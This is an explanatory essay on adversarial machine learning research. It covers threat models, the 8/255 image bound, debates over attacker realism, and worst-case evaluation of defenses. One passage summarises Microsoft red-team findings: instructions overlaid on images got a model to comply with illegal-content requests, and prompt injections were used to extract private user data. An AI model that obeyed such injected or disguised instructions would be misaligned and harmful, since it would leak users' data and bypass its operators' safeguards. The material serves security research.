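# Publication incentives and realism standards in adversarial machine learning research

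## What an attack paper claims and how it is published

Adversarial machine learning is the study of how to attack and defend systems that learn from data. A machine learning model is a program whose behavior depends on a large set of numbers, called parameters or weights, which a training procedure fits to examples. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy from the US standards agency NIST, limits the field to attacks that exploit this statistical way of working. Breaking into the server that hosts a model is ordinary computer security. The field is about twenty years old and has produced well over ten thousand papers. Its researchers have long argued over whether the attackers in those papers resemble real ones, and whether the way conferences judge papers pushes researchers toward the wrong problems. Much of the vocabulary of that argument comes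 from one kind of experiment on images.

### A picture changed by 8/255

An adversarial example is an input deliberately altered to make a model get it wrong. In the usual experiment, the attacker starts with a photograph that an image classifier labels correctly and may change every pixel by up to 8/255. *Adversarial ML Problems Are Getting Harder to Solve and to Evaluate* (Rando, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) gives this limit as its example of the field's early, simple assumptions about attackers.

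A digital color image stores three numbers for each pixel (red, green and blue), each between 0 and 255. Researchers usually divide them by 255 so that they run from 0 to 1, hence the fraction. A red value of 120 may end up anywhere from 112 to 128, a shift of about 3% of the full range, which is hard to see. But the limit applies to each number separately, so the attacker can move all of them at once, and a picture of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 of them. Formally, the attacker has an image x with the correct label y and looks for the change δ that solves

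maximize loss(f(x + δ), y), subject to |δᵢ| ≤ 8/255 for every i,

where f is the model and the loss measures how wrong its answer is. A gradient-based attack uses the model's own derivatives, which show for each number whether raising or lowering it increases the loss. The simplest case is a linear model, whose score is a weighted sum of its inputs. Moving every input by ε in the harmful direction shifts that score by ε times the sum of the sizes of the weights, so a great many tiny pushes add up to a large one.

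Random noise mostly cancels itself out, so it harms a classifier less than deliberate changes do. *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues, 2013) compared the two on handwritten digits. Noise with a standard deviation of 1, on pixels running from 0 to 1, left the digits hardly readable, yet the classifier still got 51% of them right. Deliberate changes of about 0.06 reduced its accuracy to zero.

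Researchers bound the changes to an image largely for practical reasons. Goodfellow (2018) points out in *Defense Against the Dark Arts* that someone must know the right answer for an altered image to judge whether the model got it wrong, and that paying people to label every attack image is slow and expensive. If the altered image stays close enough to a labeled one, the old label still holds and a computer can do the scoring. Goodfellow calls this setup a "toy game" that is useful for basic research because it is clear and very hard for the defender to win, but says it does not model real security scenarios.

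Goodfellow coined the term "adversarial example" while helping to write the 2013 paper and has since broadened its definition. Under the later definition, the attacker does not have to start from a clean image or make a small change. A phone photograph of an apple in a mesh bag counts if the photographer chose the bag to confuse the model. The attempt does not have to succeed either. The field's standard score, the attack success rate, is the share of attempts that reach the attacker's goal as the attack paper defines it, so it would always be 100% if only successes counted as adversarial examples.

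### What a threat model contains

Fooling a classifier is one of several things an attacker might want to do. The main attacks are these:

- Evasion: altering an input to a finished model so that the model gets it wrong.
- Poisoning: tampering with training data to change what a model learns.
- Model extraction: recovering a model's parameters or design, or building a working copy, by studying its answers.
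- Membership inference: working out whether a given record was in a model's training data.
- Jailbreak: a prompt by which a language model's user gets around the restrictions on its output.
- Prompt injection: hiding instructions in text that a language model reads, such as a web page, so that it follows them.

An attack paper needs a threat model, a statement of what the attacker wants, knows and can do, and how they proceed. *Wild Patterns* (Biggio and Roli, 2017), a history of the field by two of its early contributors, sets out these four parts, and most later work keeps them.

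An attacker may want to get something past the model, make it useless to everyone else, or extract private information from it. The goal can also be more or less specific. In Goodfellow's example, an intruder trying to enter a building guarded by face recognition has to be mistaken for someone with access, not just for any other person.

Biggio and Roli divide an attacker's knowledge into the training data, the features (the properties of an input that the model works from), the learning algorithm and the trained weights. A white-box attacker knows all of them. A black-box attacker can at most send inputs and see outputs. "Gray-box" covers the cases in between, though papers use the terms "white-box" and "black-box" inconsistently. Biggio and Roli observe that even an attacker with "zero knowledge" knows something. For example, anyone attacking a classifier of animal photographs knows that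 its inputs are pixels and that it was trained on pictures of animals.

Capability covers what the attacker can change, such as the training data or only the inputs to the finished model, and by how much. The 8/255 bound is a limit on capability. Strategy is the method that follows from the rest. An attacker who has the model's weights can compute gradients. An attacker without them usually relies on queries, which are inputs sent to the model to see its output. That output is sometimes only a label and sometimes a probability for each possible answer.

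An attacker who cannot query a model may still rely on transfer, the tendency of inputs that fool one model to fool another. Szegedy and colleagues split 60,000 digit images in half, trained networks on each half, and altered test images to fool one of the networks. A network trained on the other half misread 5.9% of the altered images, compared with 2.1% of the originals, so the changes hardly transferred at their original size. When the team enlarged the changes from about 0.06 to 0.1, the error rate rose to 43%, while random noise of the same strength produced an error rate of 2.7%.

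Goodfellow reproduces a stronger result, which Liu and colleagues obtained in 2016. They built images to fool four networks at once, and a fifth network, not used to build them, classified only 0% to 6% of them correctly. The typical change to a value was about 17 levels out of 255, about twice the most that the 8/255 bound allows for any single value. Attacks do transfer between networks, but how well they transfer depends a good deal on how much the attacker may change the image.

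The bound does not carry over to language models. Rando and colleagues explain that image researchers had to require that the picture stay nearly the same, because turning a picture of a cat into a picture of a dog is not an attack, whereas a harmful answer is harmful whatever the prompt looked like. Work on jailbreaks therefore usually sets no limit on the input. Success is also harder to score than in image classification, where a mistake is obvious. Somebody must judge whether a paragraph is harmful, and researchers often use another language model to do it.

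### One malware detector and three attackers

A program might classify PDF files as harmful or harmless by counting certain keywords in each file's internal structure. Limits on pixel changes don't apply to attacks on such a program, but the malicious code must still run after the attacker changes the file. For that reason, according to *Towards Adversarial Malware Detection* (2018), attackers in this research are typically allowed only to add content.

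If the attacker has the detector's weights, perhaps because the vendor ships the model inside its software, the attacker does all the work on their own computer. They can use the gradient to find which additions lower the file's score fastest, and check each version there. The vendor sees nothing until the finished file arrives. *Towards Adversarial Malware Detection* reviews experiments in which adding fewer than ten keywords was enough to get past a simple linear detector.

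A second attacker doesn't have the weights, only access to an online service that accepts files and returns a verdict. This attacker can collect PDFs, label them with the service's answers, and train a surrogate model that imitates the detector. The attacker then applies the first attacker's method to the surrogate, hoping that the result also works on the real detector. This approach works better if the service returns a score as well as a yes or no. However, the vendor can charge for queries, limit them, or notice a stream of nearly identical files.

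The third attacker has only the target system. They email the file to a company and wait. Some days later an infected machine makes contact, the file turns up on a public blocklist, or nothing happens. If nothing happens, the detector could have caught the file, a different filter could have caught it, or the recipient could have never opened it. If an answer takes three days, a hundred attempts made one after another take ten months. Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2022), in *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients*, call such systems "invisible", meaning that outsiders may not learn whether anything happened, when, or why. The security researcher Nicholas Carlini describes malware detection in general in much the same way in his slides *Adversarial attacks that matter*, listing almost no query access, unknown features and an unknown model.

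The detector has the same weights in all three cases. An attack success rate measured for the first attacker is a fact about the model, but it doesn't show how often the third attacker would succeed.

The third attacker also faces a whole ML system, meaning the deployed product, of which the trained model is one part. Other components prepare the input and decide what to do with the output. Apruzzese and colleagues note that some inputs never reach the model because a list of known threats catches them first. The other components can also help the attacker. Apruzzese and colleagues describe work by Xiao and colleagues on the step that resizes images before classification. Resizing produced a different picture from the original, so the attack on the system succeeded even though the model correctly labeled the picture it received.

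PDF detectors also provided an early lesson in adaptive attacks, which are designed with knowledge of the defense they target. In 2013 Nedim Šrndić and Pavel Laskov reported that their most aggressive attack on a nonlinear detector had worked for only 0.025% of malicious files, and they attributed this robustness to the nonlinearity. Biggio and Roli reply that the attack suited linear detectors and was too weak against others. Later in 2013, Biggio, Corona and colleagues, including Šrndić and Laskov, published *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time*, which used a gradient-based attack and easily evaded nonlinear detectors.

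Goodfellow writes that the outcome depends on who moves first. A defender who moves second can train on the attacks and usually wins, but the problem becomes extremely difficult when the attacker moves second and can study the defense. Testing defenses against such adaptive attacks has since become standard, though it is easy to do badly. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) bypassed thirteen recently published defenses whose authors had tried to test them against adaptive attacks.

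### From spam filters to thousands of papers

Biggio and Roli date the first work in the field to 2004, when Dalvi and colleagues, and soon afterwards Lowd and Meek, showed that a few well-chosen changes to the wording could get a spam message past a linear filter while keeping it readable. Real spammers were already trying to get past filters by misspelling suspicious words and padding messages with innocent ones. From 2005 they put their text inside images, and later they added random noise to defeat the software that read it. By 2007 the subject had a workshop at NIPS, the machine learning conference now called NeurIPS.

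Two lines of work came together in 2013. Biggio and colleagues, who came from security, wanted to know how a malware author might evade a detector. Szegedy and colleagues were trying to understand what image networks had learned. They searched for the smallest change that would alter a network's output, expecting something meaningful such as a different background, but found changes that people could barely see.

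Their paper treats this as a puzzle about generalization, a model's ability to handle inputs it has not seen before. They ask how images indistinguishable from ordinary ones can confuse a network that generalizes well. When they also trained a small network on the altered images, its error on handwritten digits fell below 1.2%, compared with about 1.3% for the best standard technique they cite. Neither the question nor the experiment involves an attacker. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014) concluded that classifiers with excellent test scores were not learning the true concepts behind the labels. In his slides, Carlini calls this early line of work "entirely focused on generalization" and describes a parallel line that did consider security.

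The two starting points led to different experiments. Researchers who want to know how unstable a network is look for the smallest input change that flips its answer. Biggio and Roli argue that a real attacker has no reason to stop there and will change the input as much as the situation allows, to be surer of success. They consider the idea that adversarial examples should be minimal the main misconception in work on evasion. Mathematical interest in small changes has continued despite this objection. *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026) still defines adversarial examples by the tiny distance between two inputs.

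The number of papers grew quickly after that. Biggio and Roli counted more than 150 in the two years before they wrote. Carlini kept a public list of papers on adversarial examples until September 2025. It had 13,697 entries, according to Waseda University's *New pages*, which announces a continuation of the list.

### Two kinds of conference

Computer scientists publish mainly at conferences, where volunteer reviewers from the same field accept or reject full papers. Papers on adversarial machine learning go to security conferences and machine learning conferences. The four leading security conferences are the ACM Conference on Computer and Communications Security, the USENIX Security Symposium, the Network and Distributed System Security Symposium, and the IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy. The machine learning conferences include NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR, where the thirteen defenses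 that Tramèr and colleagues broke had appeared, and smaller meetings such as AISTATS.

Security reviewers expect a paper to specify an attacker. USENIX's guidance for machine learning papers requires a threat model that names the attacker and the parts of the system under threat, and that addresses how general and practical the attack is. A paper on robustness must have "a clear security flavour", with an adversary who intends to affect the system's performance. For its 2026 symposium, USENIX also required authors to share their code and data, or explain why they could not, as a condition of acceptance. Security venues also accept "systematization of knowledge" (SoK) papers, which organize and assess earlier research. USENIX's preliminary call for 2027 limits the main text to 13 pages and does not require reviewers to read appendices, so a threat model spelled out only in an appendix may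 go unread.

Machine learning reviewers first consider what a paper contributes to knowledge about learning. On the 2026 AISTATS review form, they judge soundness, significance and novelty separately. A reviewer who finds the attacker implausible can mark the paper down for significance, but the form does not prompt reviewers to consider plausibility. Under its 2026 guidelines, NeurIPS sorts submissions by type, including theory, negative results and "use-inspired" work, which addresses a particular real-world application. It expects most papers to fall under "general".

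A new gradient-based attack might lower the accuracy of the best-defended image classifier by a few percentage points, under the 8/255 bound and with full access to the weights. This can be a complete result at a machine learning conference because it corrects what people believed about the defense. Under the USENIX guidance, the authors would also have to say who the attacker is and how practical the attack would be.

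## The case for studying attackers who exist

Critics who want more realistic research accept that a paper about an attack can be correct and worth publishing without describing anyone who would use the attack, but they object when its authors call it security work. They argue that security research needs an attacker with a goal and a reason to choose the method in the paper. The usual attacker in image papers has no such reason, because real attackers have easier methods and face whole products rather than a single model. Researchers should therefore choose problems by asking how much money and effort an attack would take and what the attacker would gain.

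### The standard rules

In *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018) surveyed well over fifty papers on defenses against small input changes and found nearly the same contest in all of them. Under these "standard rules", the attacker starts from an input drawn at random from the model's usual data and can change it only within a fixed bound, as in the 8/255 experiment. They criticize only papers that give security as their motivation, and they exempt some older work on spam, malware and network intrusion.

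The rules fix the starting input and how much an attacker can change it, but real attackers often choose both. Gilmer and colleagues sort attackers by how free they are to make these choices.

| What the attacker may submit | Example |
|---|---|
| A given input, changed so slightly that nobody can tell | None found |
| A given input, changed in any way that preserves its content | Streaming a pay-per-view boxing match past a copyright filter |
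| Anything that looks genuine to a person | A banned visitor in disguise, passing both cameras and guards |
| Anything that carries a required payload | Spam that still advertises, or malware that still runs |
| Anything at all | Unlocking a stolen phone that recognizes its owner's face |

The first row comes closest to the standard rules, and the team could not find a real product or service that it fitted. Subtlety can help an attacker deny involvement or keep using a trick for longer, but an attacker who can't manage it may still succeed with something cruder. People watching a pirated boxing match, for example, will put up with odd cropping. The bound on pixel changes is also a poor stand-in for human vision. Shifting a photograph sideways by one pixel is barely visible, yet it changes many pixel values by far more than the bound allows.

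Gilmer and colleagues tested the best available defense for handwritten digits, which other researchers had failed to break with perturbations inside the bound it was designed for. When they left the strokes of each digit alone and changed the background without limit, the classifier got every digit wrong. A cruder attack, which drew a line across the image at a random angle, required no knowledge of the model and found an error after a median of six queries.

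### A stop sign on the ground

Defense papers often cite the risk that a self-driving car will misread a doctored stop sign. Gilmer and colleagues point out that someone who wanted to cause a crash could knock the sign over instead. That works in any light and from any angle, and it takes none of the expertise needed to design a subtle pattern, which may fail against the model in the car. Carmakers have to handle fallen signs anyway, because wind blows them over, and they also have to handle intersections that lack a sign they should have and people wearing T-shirts printed with road signs. Making a classifier resist tiny changes might therefore be a bad trade if it then reads ordinary signs less well.

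The team applies the same reasoning to other stock examples. A driver who wants to avoid traffic cameras can spray the license plate with a coating that overexposes the photograph, so a human reviewer can't read it either. A bank teller can catch a check that fools only the machine. An intruder who has to pass a guard would rather wear a good prosthetic disguise than patterned glasses that fool only the camera.

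The simplest attack is to submit ordinary inputs until the model gets one wrong, which Gilmer and colleagues call the "test set attack". If a classifier misreads 5% of ordinary images, the attacker can expect an error after about 20 tries. Many of the defenses they reviewed raised this ordinary error rate and so made the attack easier. They reproduce a comparison by Kannan, Kurakin and Goodfellow in which one defense was preferable to an undefended model only if attackers of exactly the assumed kind were present at least 7.1% of the time.

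Goodfellow co-authored the 2018 paper but recorded his disagreement with this part of it. He argues that the volume of a model's errors usually matters less than whether an attacker can find them easily, repeat them and reuse them on other models. Gradient-based attacks find such errors predictably, even when they make up a tiny share of all possible inputs. By that standard, the test set attack is limited, because it gives the attacker whatever error happens to turn up and is little help to one who needs a specific error.

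### A research problem or a threat

Gilmer and colleagues suggest that authors could present work on small changes as a contribution to machine learning rather than to security. The errors this work finds are still worth removing if possible. This would return the subject to the question about generalization that Szegedy and colleagues asked in 2013. The experiments could stay the same, but authors would have to stop claiming that their defenses make deployed products safer.

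Catherine Olsson, whom Gilmer and colleagues thank for comments, made a similar distinction in *Unsolved research problems vs. real-world threat models* (2019). Making an image classifier immune to tiny changes in its input is an unsolved research problem because nobody knows how to do it, whether or not anyone would exploit the weakness. A real-world threat model requires an attacker who would exploit it. Olsson wrote that machine learning experts usually know the difference, while people in media and policy often miss it.

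In his talk *Some Lessons from Adversarial Machine Learning*, Carlini makes the same distinction about a well-known photograph of a cat, altered so that a classifier labels it guacamole. He says the picture is "not a real threat" but points to something fundamental about how models behave. In his 2021 slides, he calls on researchers to attack real systems such as content filters and ad blockers, but also writes that he cares more about learning something new from a defense than about whether it is robust. In *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) also give a reason for this research that doesn't depend on an attacker, which is to measure how far machines remain from human perception.

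Relabeling the work as basic research does not answer every criticism in the 2018 paper. Goodfellow and his co-authors had hoped that a solution to this toy problem would carry over to other problems. Gilmer and colleagues report that the best methods simply train on the bounded attack itself, and that the resulting robustness does not seem to extend to other kinds of change, which is disappointing even for basic research.

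Some researchers in this area still make the security claim. Research on certified robustness seeks mathematical proof that no change within a given bound can alter a model's answer. *Certified Robustness Does Not (Yet) Imply Model Security* (2025) argues that this research is out of line with the security of models and may even harm it, and calls for work that starts from applications. The paper still describes adversarial examples as a growing risk wherever someone has an incentive to manipulate a system.

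### The product around the model

*Security and Machine Learning in the Real World* (Evtimov, Cui and colleagues, 2020) draws on full access to deployed systems with millions of users. It argues that most relevant attackers cannot make tiny changes to a model's input, and are not limited to them. The first point applies to someone standing in front of a camera, who controls only objects and can't set the resulting pixels to within 8/255. The second applies to someone uploading a picture to an online recognition service, who controls every pixel and can replace the whole picture. The paper concludes that no known defense, broken or unbroken, offers guarantees against the attacks most likely to occur in practice.

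They found that many vulnerabilities came from the ordinary program code that combined the outputs of several models. If one model failed to stop an invalid input, the next would process it. They also found that attackers seldom succeeded on the first attempt, even when they knew every software component and all of the model's parameters, so a system could stop answering after several suspicious inputs. On video, physical objects built to fool a model worked in only some frames, and a defender could treat that inconsistency as a warning. The paper doesn't name the systems or give success rates, so readers have to take these observations largely on trust.

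A realistic attacker in this sense can be strong and well informed. Evtimov and colleagues tell practitioners to plan for adaptive attackers who know the defense. They aim to raise the "work factor", an older security term for the effort an attack requires.

Apruzzese and colleagues defend four positions, the first of which is that the threat model should cover the whole system. Authors should state what the attacker knows about every component, what the attacker can read or change there, and exactly what output the attacker sees. An attacker who knows a model perfectly but knows nothing about the step that prepares its input has only limited knowledge of the system. Apruzzese and colleagues would replace "white-box" and "black-box" with perfect, limited or zero knowledge of a named component. They would also use "evasion" only for the goal of getting past a detector, since an attacker may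 reach that goal by poisoning the training data or by ignoring the model.

Microsoft's red team attacks the company's own products to find weaknesses. Its paper *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues, 2025) reports that basic techniques often work as well as gradient-based ones, and sometimes better. One model that reads both text and images usually refused a typed request for illegal content, but often complied when the team laid the same kind of instructions over a picture. Another operation exploited more than a single model's error. The team used handwritten prompt injections to discover a product's internal functions, get the model to write a script that called them, and extract private user data.

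Bullwinkel and colleagues recommend concentrating on simple techniques because real attackers are more likely to try them. Such techniques were often enough in their own red-team operations, but red teams only imitate attackers. They also observe that handwritten jailbreaks circulate much more widely on online forums than the strings of characters that gradient methods produce, which is better evidence about what people choose.

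Other recent work also starts from the whole product. *Where Do LLM-based Systems Break?* (2026) maps attacks on a healthcare application as trees of steps that run through the user, the web application, the language model and its external tools. *AI Security Priorities* (2026) defines its field much more broadly than the study of altered inputs, to include protecting model weights and containing malicious AI agents.

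### From benefit and cost to a countermeasure

The second position of Apruzzese and colleagues is that a threat model must include costs for both sides. Their reasoning has three steps, each of which combines two rough estimates:

1. The attacker's benefit and cost determine how likely the attack is. High benefit at low cost makes it very likely, and low benefit at high cost makes it unlikely.
2. The attack's likelihood and the damage it would do determine the risk.
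3. The risk and the price of a defense determine whether to build it. A cheap defense against a high risk is worth having, an expensive one against a low risk is not, and the cases in between are a matter of judgment.

A malware author who can only email a PDF to a company and wait has never seen the company's detector, so computing gradients would mean building an imitation of it. If repackaged old malware gets through anyway, that extra work brings no benefit, and the gradient-based attack is unlikely. The damage from an infection would be equally high with either method, so the risk is moderate, and an expensive defense against gradient-based attacks is probably a low priority. But if the vendor ships the detector's weights inside its software, the attack becomes easier and more likely, and the same reasoning may favor the defense.

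Researchers tend to overlook labor when they estimate the cost of an attack. Apruzzese and colleagues note that the winners of a phishing contest needed the fewest queries but also the most time. They also quote Konstantin Berlin, the head of AI at the security company Sophos, who says the expensive part is engineering a tool that produces varied attacks with no obvious shared trait, not calculating an adversarial example. He bet that Sophos would block most published attacks within hours if someone used them at scale. Biggio replied that he and his colleagues had never thought of bypassing a complete antivirus product, only of showing that some detection methods were much less secure than people supposed. Apruzzese and colleagues think both men have a point, since Berlin was considering mass attacks while many papers describe a subtle one.

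Estimates of damage also depend on whose losses are included. Apruzzese and colleagues describe a customer whose malware detector misses a ransomware attack. If the customer pays the ransom, the attacker gains what the customer loses, but the detector's vendor may lose almost nothing because its contract limits its liability. If the customer refuses, the attacker gains nothing and the customer still has damaged systems, while the vendor may even earn a fee for helping to repair them. A vendor that counts only its own losses could therefore skip a defense that would be well worth the money to its customers.

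*Expanding ML-Documentation Standards For Better Security* (2025) repeats the argument about costs and finds that most attack research concerns evasion, while practitioners worry most about poisoning and model theft. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) applies the same logic to programs that monitor network traffic for intruders. It argues that, for these programs, most defenses against gradient-based attacks require a lot of resources and bring little benefit.

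### Working with companies and releasing code

Outsiders rarely have the details needed for estimates like these, so the third position is that researchers and companies must work together. Apruzzese and colleagues cite an attack in which altered characters made Google Translate give wrong translations. The researchers who ran the attack could not tell whether the fault lay in the model or in the step that prepared the text. Apruzzese and colleagues do not expect companies to publish their systems, but they ask for bug bounties with clear rules, staff who answer researchers' requests, and high-level diagrams that would let academics build more realistic test systems.

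The fourth position is that authors must be able to release their code without fear of blame. The team borrows the term "just culture" for an approach that expects mistakes and looks for their causes instead of punishing whoever made them. Their example is DeepSec, a platform for testing attacks and defenses. Its own evaluation was flawed, and other researchers found some of the flaws because its authors had published the code. Apruzzese and colleagues suspect that fear of this kind of exposure keeps others from publishing their code.

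They phrase all four positions with "must" but add that a paper can ignore these positions and still be valid. They also accept that it can be legitimate for research to assume an attacker with perfect knowledge. They object to the direction of the field as a whole, and to reviewers who reject a defense only because it assumes an attacker with less than perfect knowledge.

### How much of "realistic" is a guess

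A researcher who has never seen inside a bank's fraud detector can't know which attacks on it are realistic. Gilmer and colleagues admit that their own scenarios are sketches that do not reflect a complete understanding of each threat. The critics' main remedy is cooperation with industry, which they have practiced to some extent. Several of Apruzzese's co-authors worked at companies such as Meta and Norton, and Evtimov's team included Microsoft researchers. But the people with the best evidence about realism then have employers who decide what they may publish. Academics without such contacts can meet a demand for realism only by guessing or by studying the few systems that are open.

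Researchers can also read too much into missing evidence about attackers. Apruzzese and colleagues examined phishing pages that had confused a commercial detector and could not rule out that attackers had used gradients to make some of them. Their paper ends by saying that perhaps real attackers do compute gradients, "but we cannot prove it yet". The 2026 paper on network intrusion correctly cites them for the lack of concrete evidence, but also states without qualification that a real attacker has no access to a deployed model's gradients. The second claim is much stronger, and one stolen or published model would be an exception to it.

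An attacker without that access may also have better options than the critics assume. *On the Trade-Off Between Transparency and Security in Adversarial Machine Learning* (2025) tested nine transfer attacks on 181 models and concluded that researchers had severely underestimated these attacks, especially against defended models. Keeping a model secret therefore protects it less than its owner might hope, although an input that fools the model may still be stopped by the rest of the product.

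### Attackers who have not appeared yet

Attackers change, and a field that studies only the current ones may be unprepared for new ones. The critics do not rule out work on future threats. Gilmer and colleagues want researchers to consider hypothetical attacks but favor those that real situations suggest. Apruzzese and colleagues would accept a paper about an attacker with a government's resources, provided the authors say so and don't make unlimited resources the default. In their scheme, an attack becomes more likely when its cost falls, and the defender revises the decision.

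Developing a defense may take much longer than revising a decision. *Adversarial ML for LLMs Is Not Making Any Progress* (2025) reports slow progress even on the toy problem of small changes to an input, and argues that the newer problems with language models are less clearly defined and harder to evaluate. If defenses take that long, some researchers have to start before an attack is cheap enough to be common. The argument from cost therefore works better for a company choosing what to deploy this year than for researchers choosing what to study over the next decade.

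One of Apruzzese's reviewers considered it reasonable for a defense to assume that the attacker can only send queries, but not for it to work only because the attacker doesn't know what the defender is doing. Apruzzese and colleagues call the remark legitimate but still think that a defense against likely attackers with limited knowledge deserves publication. Such a defense can be useful as long as its assumption holds, so a paper that proposes one should describe what would happen if the attacker learned how it worked.

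Simple attacks also do not make sophisticated ones harmless. A stop sign lying on the ground is obvious to the next person who passes, while a doctored sign might stay up for weeks, and an attacker who values that delay may accept the extra effort. The critics' best reply is that work on simple attacks should come first. Gilmer and colleagues point out that a sophisticated attacker can do anything a simple one can, as long as both may make the same kinds of change. A classifier that fails when someone draws a line across the picture will also fail against an expert who is free to draw one. But research on small changes could still matter when the expert has to stay unnoticed and so can't draw the line.

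Researchers who study realistic systems can still use sophisticated attacks. *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System to Transferable Adversarial Attacks* (2025) applied transfer attacks to a malware detector in use. It urges researchers to look for existing systems in which an attack would cause a specific harm, instead of imagining applications for a model and attacking those.

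## The case for assuming the strongest attacker

Researchers who assume the strongest attacker distrust the cost-benefit estimates that critics recommend. To rank threats this way, a company has to guess who will attack it, what they will know and how much they will spend, and its guess may be out of date within a year. A defense that holds even when the attacker knows everything about it doesn't depend on that guess. Supporters of worst-case testing also value it because it lets readers compare different groups' defenses by the same test.

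### Secrets that leak

In 1883 the Dutch linguist Auguste Kerckhoffs published six principles for military ciphers. One, now known as Kerckhoffs's principle, was that the system "must not require secrecy". An enemy who captured the equipment should gain nothing, because the protection lies in a key that its owners can change. Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, later restated this as "The enemy knows the system being used".

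Hall, Mundahl and Park (2025), in *The Pitfalls of "Security by Obscurity"*, explain why computer security adopted the principle. They accept that hiding a system can help, since an attacker must first learn how it works. They object to secrecy as the main protection because it gives the owner a false sense of security. Hiding a flaw also leaves it in place for someone else to find.

*On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* applies the principle to machine learning. Researchers should assume that the attacker knows how a defense works, even if the attacker has no access to the model's weights. The defender may still keep a small secret if it is easy to replace after a leak and nobody can extract it by querying the system. Random numbers drawn afresh for each input meet both conditions, but a single random vector added to every output does not, because an attacker can recover it by subtracting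 the expected output from the observed one. *Bridging machine learning and cryptography in defence against adversarial attacks* (2018) proposes a defense with this kind of secret, a key that the attacker lacks despite knowing the architecture and the training data and seeing every output.

A model's weights are a poor secret by these two conditions. Replacing them means training another model. *A Marauder's Map of Security and Privacy in Machine Learning* (2018) points out that query access is enough to train a surrogate, and that a black-box model may later become a white-box one. The owner might publish the weights or ship them inside an app, or someone might steal them. A defense that relied on their secrecy could then fail for every customer at once.

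Anyone can download an open-weight model, so an attacker has full access to it from the start. *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* (CBS News, 2026) reports that China has embraced such models. Closed models can also leak their weights and other information. *Stolen AI Reasoning Could Help China Build Cheaper Rivals* (Townsend, 2026) describes a flaw at OpenAI that let researchers move reasoning traces, the working a model produces before its answer, from one model to another. A competitor might have been able to use these traces to train a rival model more cheaply.

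However, Kerckhoffs's principle covers only what the attacker knows. It gives no reason to think that someone standing in front of a camera can set individual pixels. The usual experiment on images assumes full knowledge, which the principle supports, but it also assumes that the attacker can change every pixel by at most 8/255, which needs a separate justification.

### When one result implies another

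The case for testing against a strong attacker also rests on a simple piece of logic. Let S be the set of attacks that an attacker can carry out, and let p(a, D) be the share of attempts in which attack a beats defense D. An attacker who chooses well achieves

worst(S, D) = the largest p(a, D) for any a in S.

Suppose that a weaker attacker's set S₁ lies entirely inside a stronger attacker's set S₂. Every attack in S₁ is also in S₂, so

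worst(S₁, D) ≤ worst(S₂, D).

A defense that holds against S₂ therefore holds against S₁. But an attack in S₂ that breaks the defense may lie outside S₁, so the break does not show that the weaker attacker could succeed.

In the PDF example, the attacker who has the detector's weights can do everything the attacker with query access can do, and the attacker with query access can do everything the one who only sends emails can do. If the detector withstands the attacker with the weights, its vendor does not need to test it against the other two. But if it fails, the vendor has learned nothing about whether it would withstand the attacker who only sends emails. So far most defenses have failed against the strongest attacker, so researchers have seldom been able to rule out weaker attackers this way.

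Even a defense that passed the usual test would not be safe from all real attackers, because the test covers only small changes to pixels and real attackers can make other changes. The test covers an outsider who lacks the weights and stays within 8/255, but not someone who crops a pirated boxing match or, as in the experiment by Gilmer and colleagues, draws a line across a digit. These last two attackers know less than the white-box attacker but can make changes that the test doesn't allow the white-box attacker to make.

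The gap is large in practice. *Position: Towards Resilience Against Adversarial Examples* (2024) cites tests by Dai and colleagues of defenses designed for several kinds of attack or for unforeseen ones. The best defense had a robustness of only 3.30% against the most effective of a wide range of attacks.

Robustness to small changes is therefore at most a necessary condition for security. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* says it is "almost certainly the case" that a model which fails against small changes will also fail against more realistic attackers. This claim is reasonable for an attacker who uploads images to a service and controls every pixel. It is less certain for an attacker who can't make precise changes, or who has only one attempt against a model they have never seen. If a product faces only attackers with these limits, robustness to small changes may not even be necessary.

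Worst-case testing is useful even when there is no attacker. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* gives the example of a system that fails once in a billion random situations. A million random tests have just under a 0.1% chance of revealing the fault, whereas a deliberate search might find it. In his talk *Some Lessons from Adversarial Machine Learning*, Carlini reasons that if someone trying to cause a failure can't do it, chance won't either. This argument has the same limit as the others. It covers only accidents that the attacker could have caused, so a search within 8/255 reveals little about snow on a road sign.

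### Seven of nine, then thirteen of thirteen

A fixed attacker lets researchers compare defenses. If one paper allows the attacker a thousand queries and another gives the attacker half the training data, nobody can tell which defense is better. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* also warns that without a threat model, a claim of robustness may be impossible to disprove.

In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) give an example of a testable claim: 90% accuracy when the attacker has full access and may change each value by at most 0.031 (about 8/255). They reject artificial limits on the attacker's computing power, and consider a defense that takes ten seconds to beat only as robust as one that takes one second.

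They therefore disagree with the critics, who think the purpose of a defense is to make attacks take more time or effort. Which side is right depends on how much time or effort the defense adds. Nine more seconds of computing won't deter anyone, but a three-day wait after each emailed file might.

Athalye and colleagues examined all nine defenses accepted at ICLR 2018 that claimed to withstand a white-box attacker but offered no mathematical proof. They attacked each defense within the limits stated in its paper. Seven relied on what the team called obfuscated gradients. These defenses rounded, randomized or repeatedly processed the input, so standard gradient-based attacks could not get a useful gradient. The inputs that fooled the model still existed, and the team found them by other means. The team beat six of the seven defenses completely, and its attack on the seventh succeeded 45% of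 the time.

The following table lists accuracy under attack for five of the nine defenses. The defenses used different images and limits, so the rows are not comparable.

| Defense | Reported by its authors | Found by Athalye and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Coarser encoding of pixel values, with training on attacks | 80% | 30% |
| Image transformations such as compression and patching | Over 60% | 0% |
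| Cleaning the image with a generative model | 46% | 9% |
| Random resizing and padding | 32.8% | 0% |
| Training on attacks built against an earlier model | 16% | 15% |

The method in the last row was one of the two that survived. The other, adversarial training, builds attacks on a model during training and teaches the model to classify them correctly. It kept 47% accuracy, in line with its authors' claims. The 80% defense in the first row added its pixel encoding to adversarial training and was weaker than adversarial training alone.

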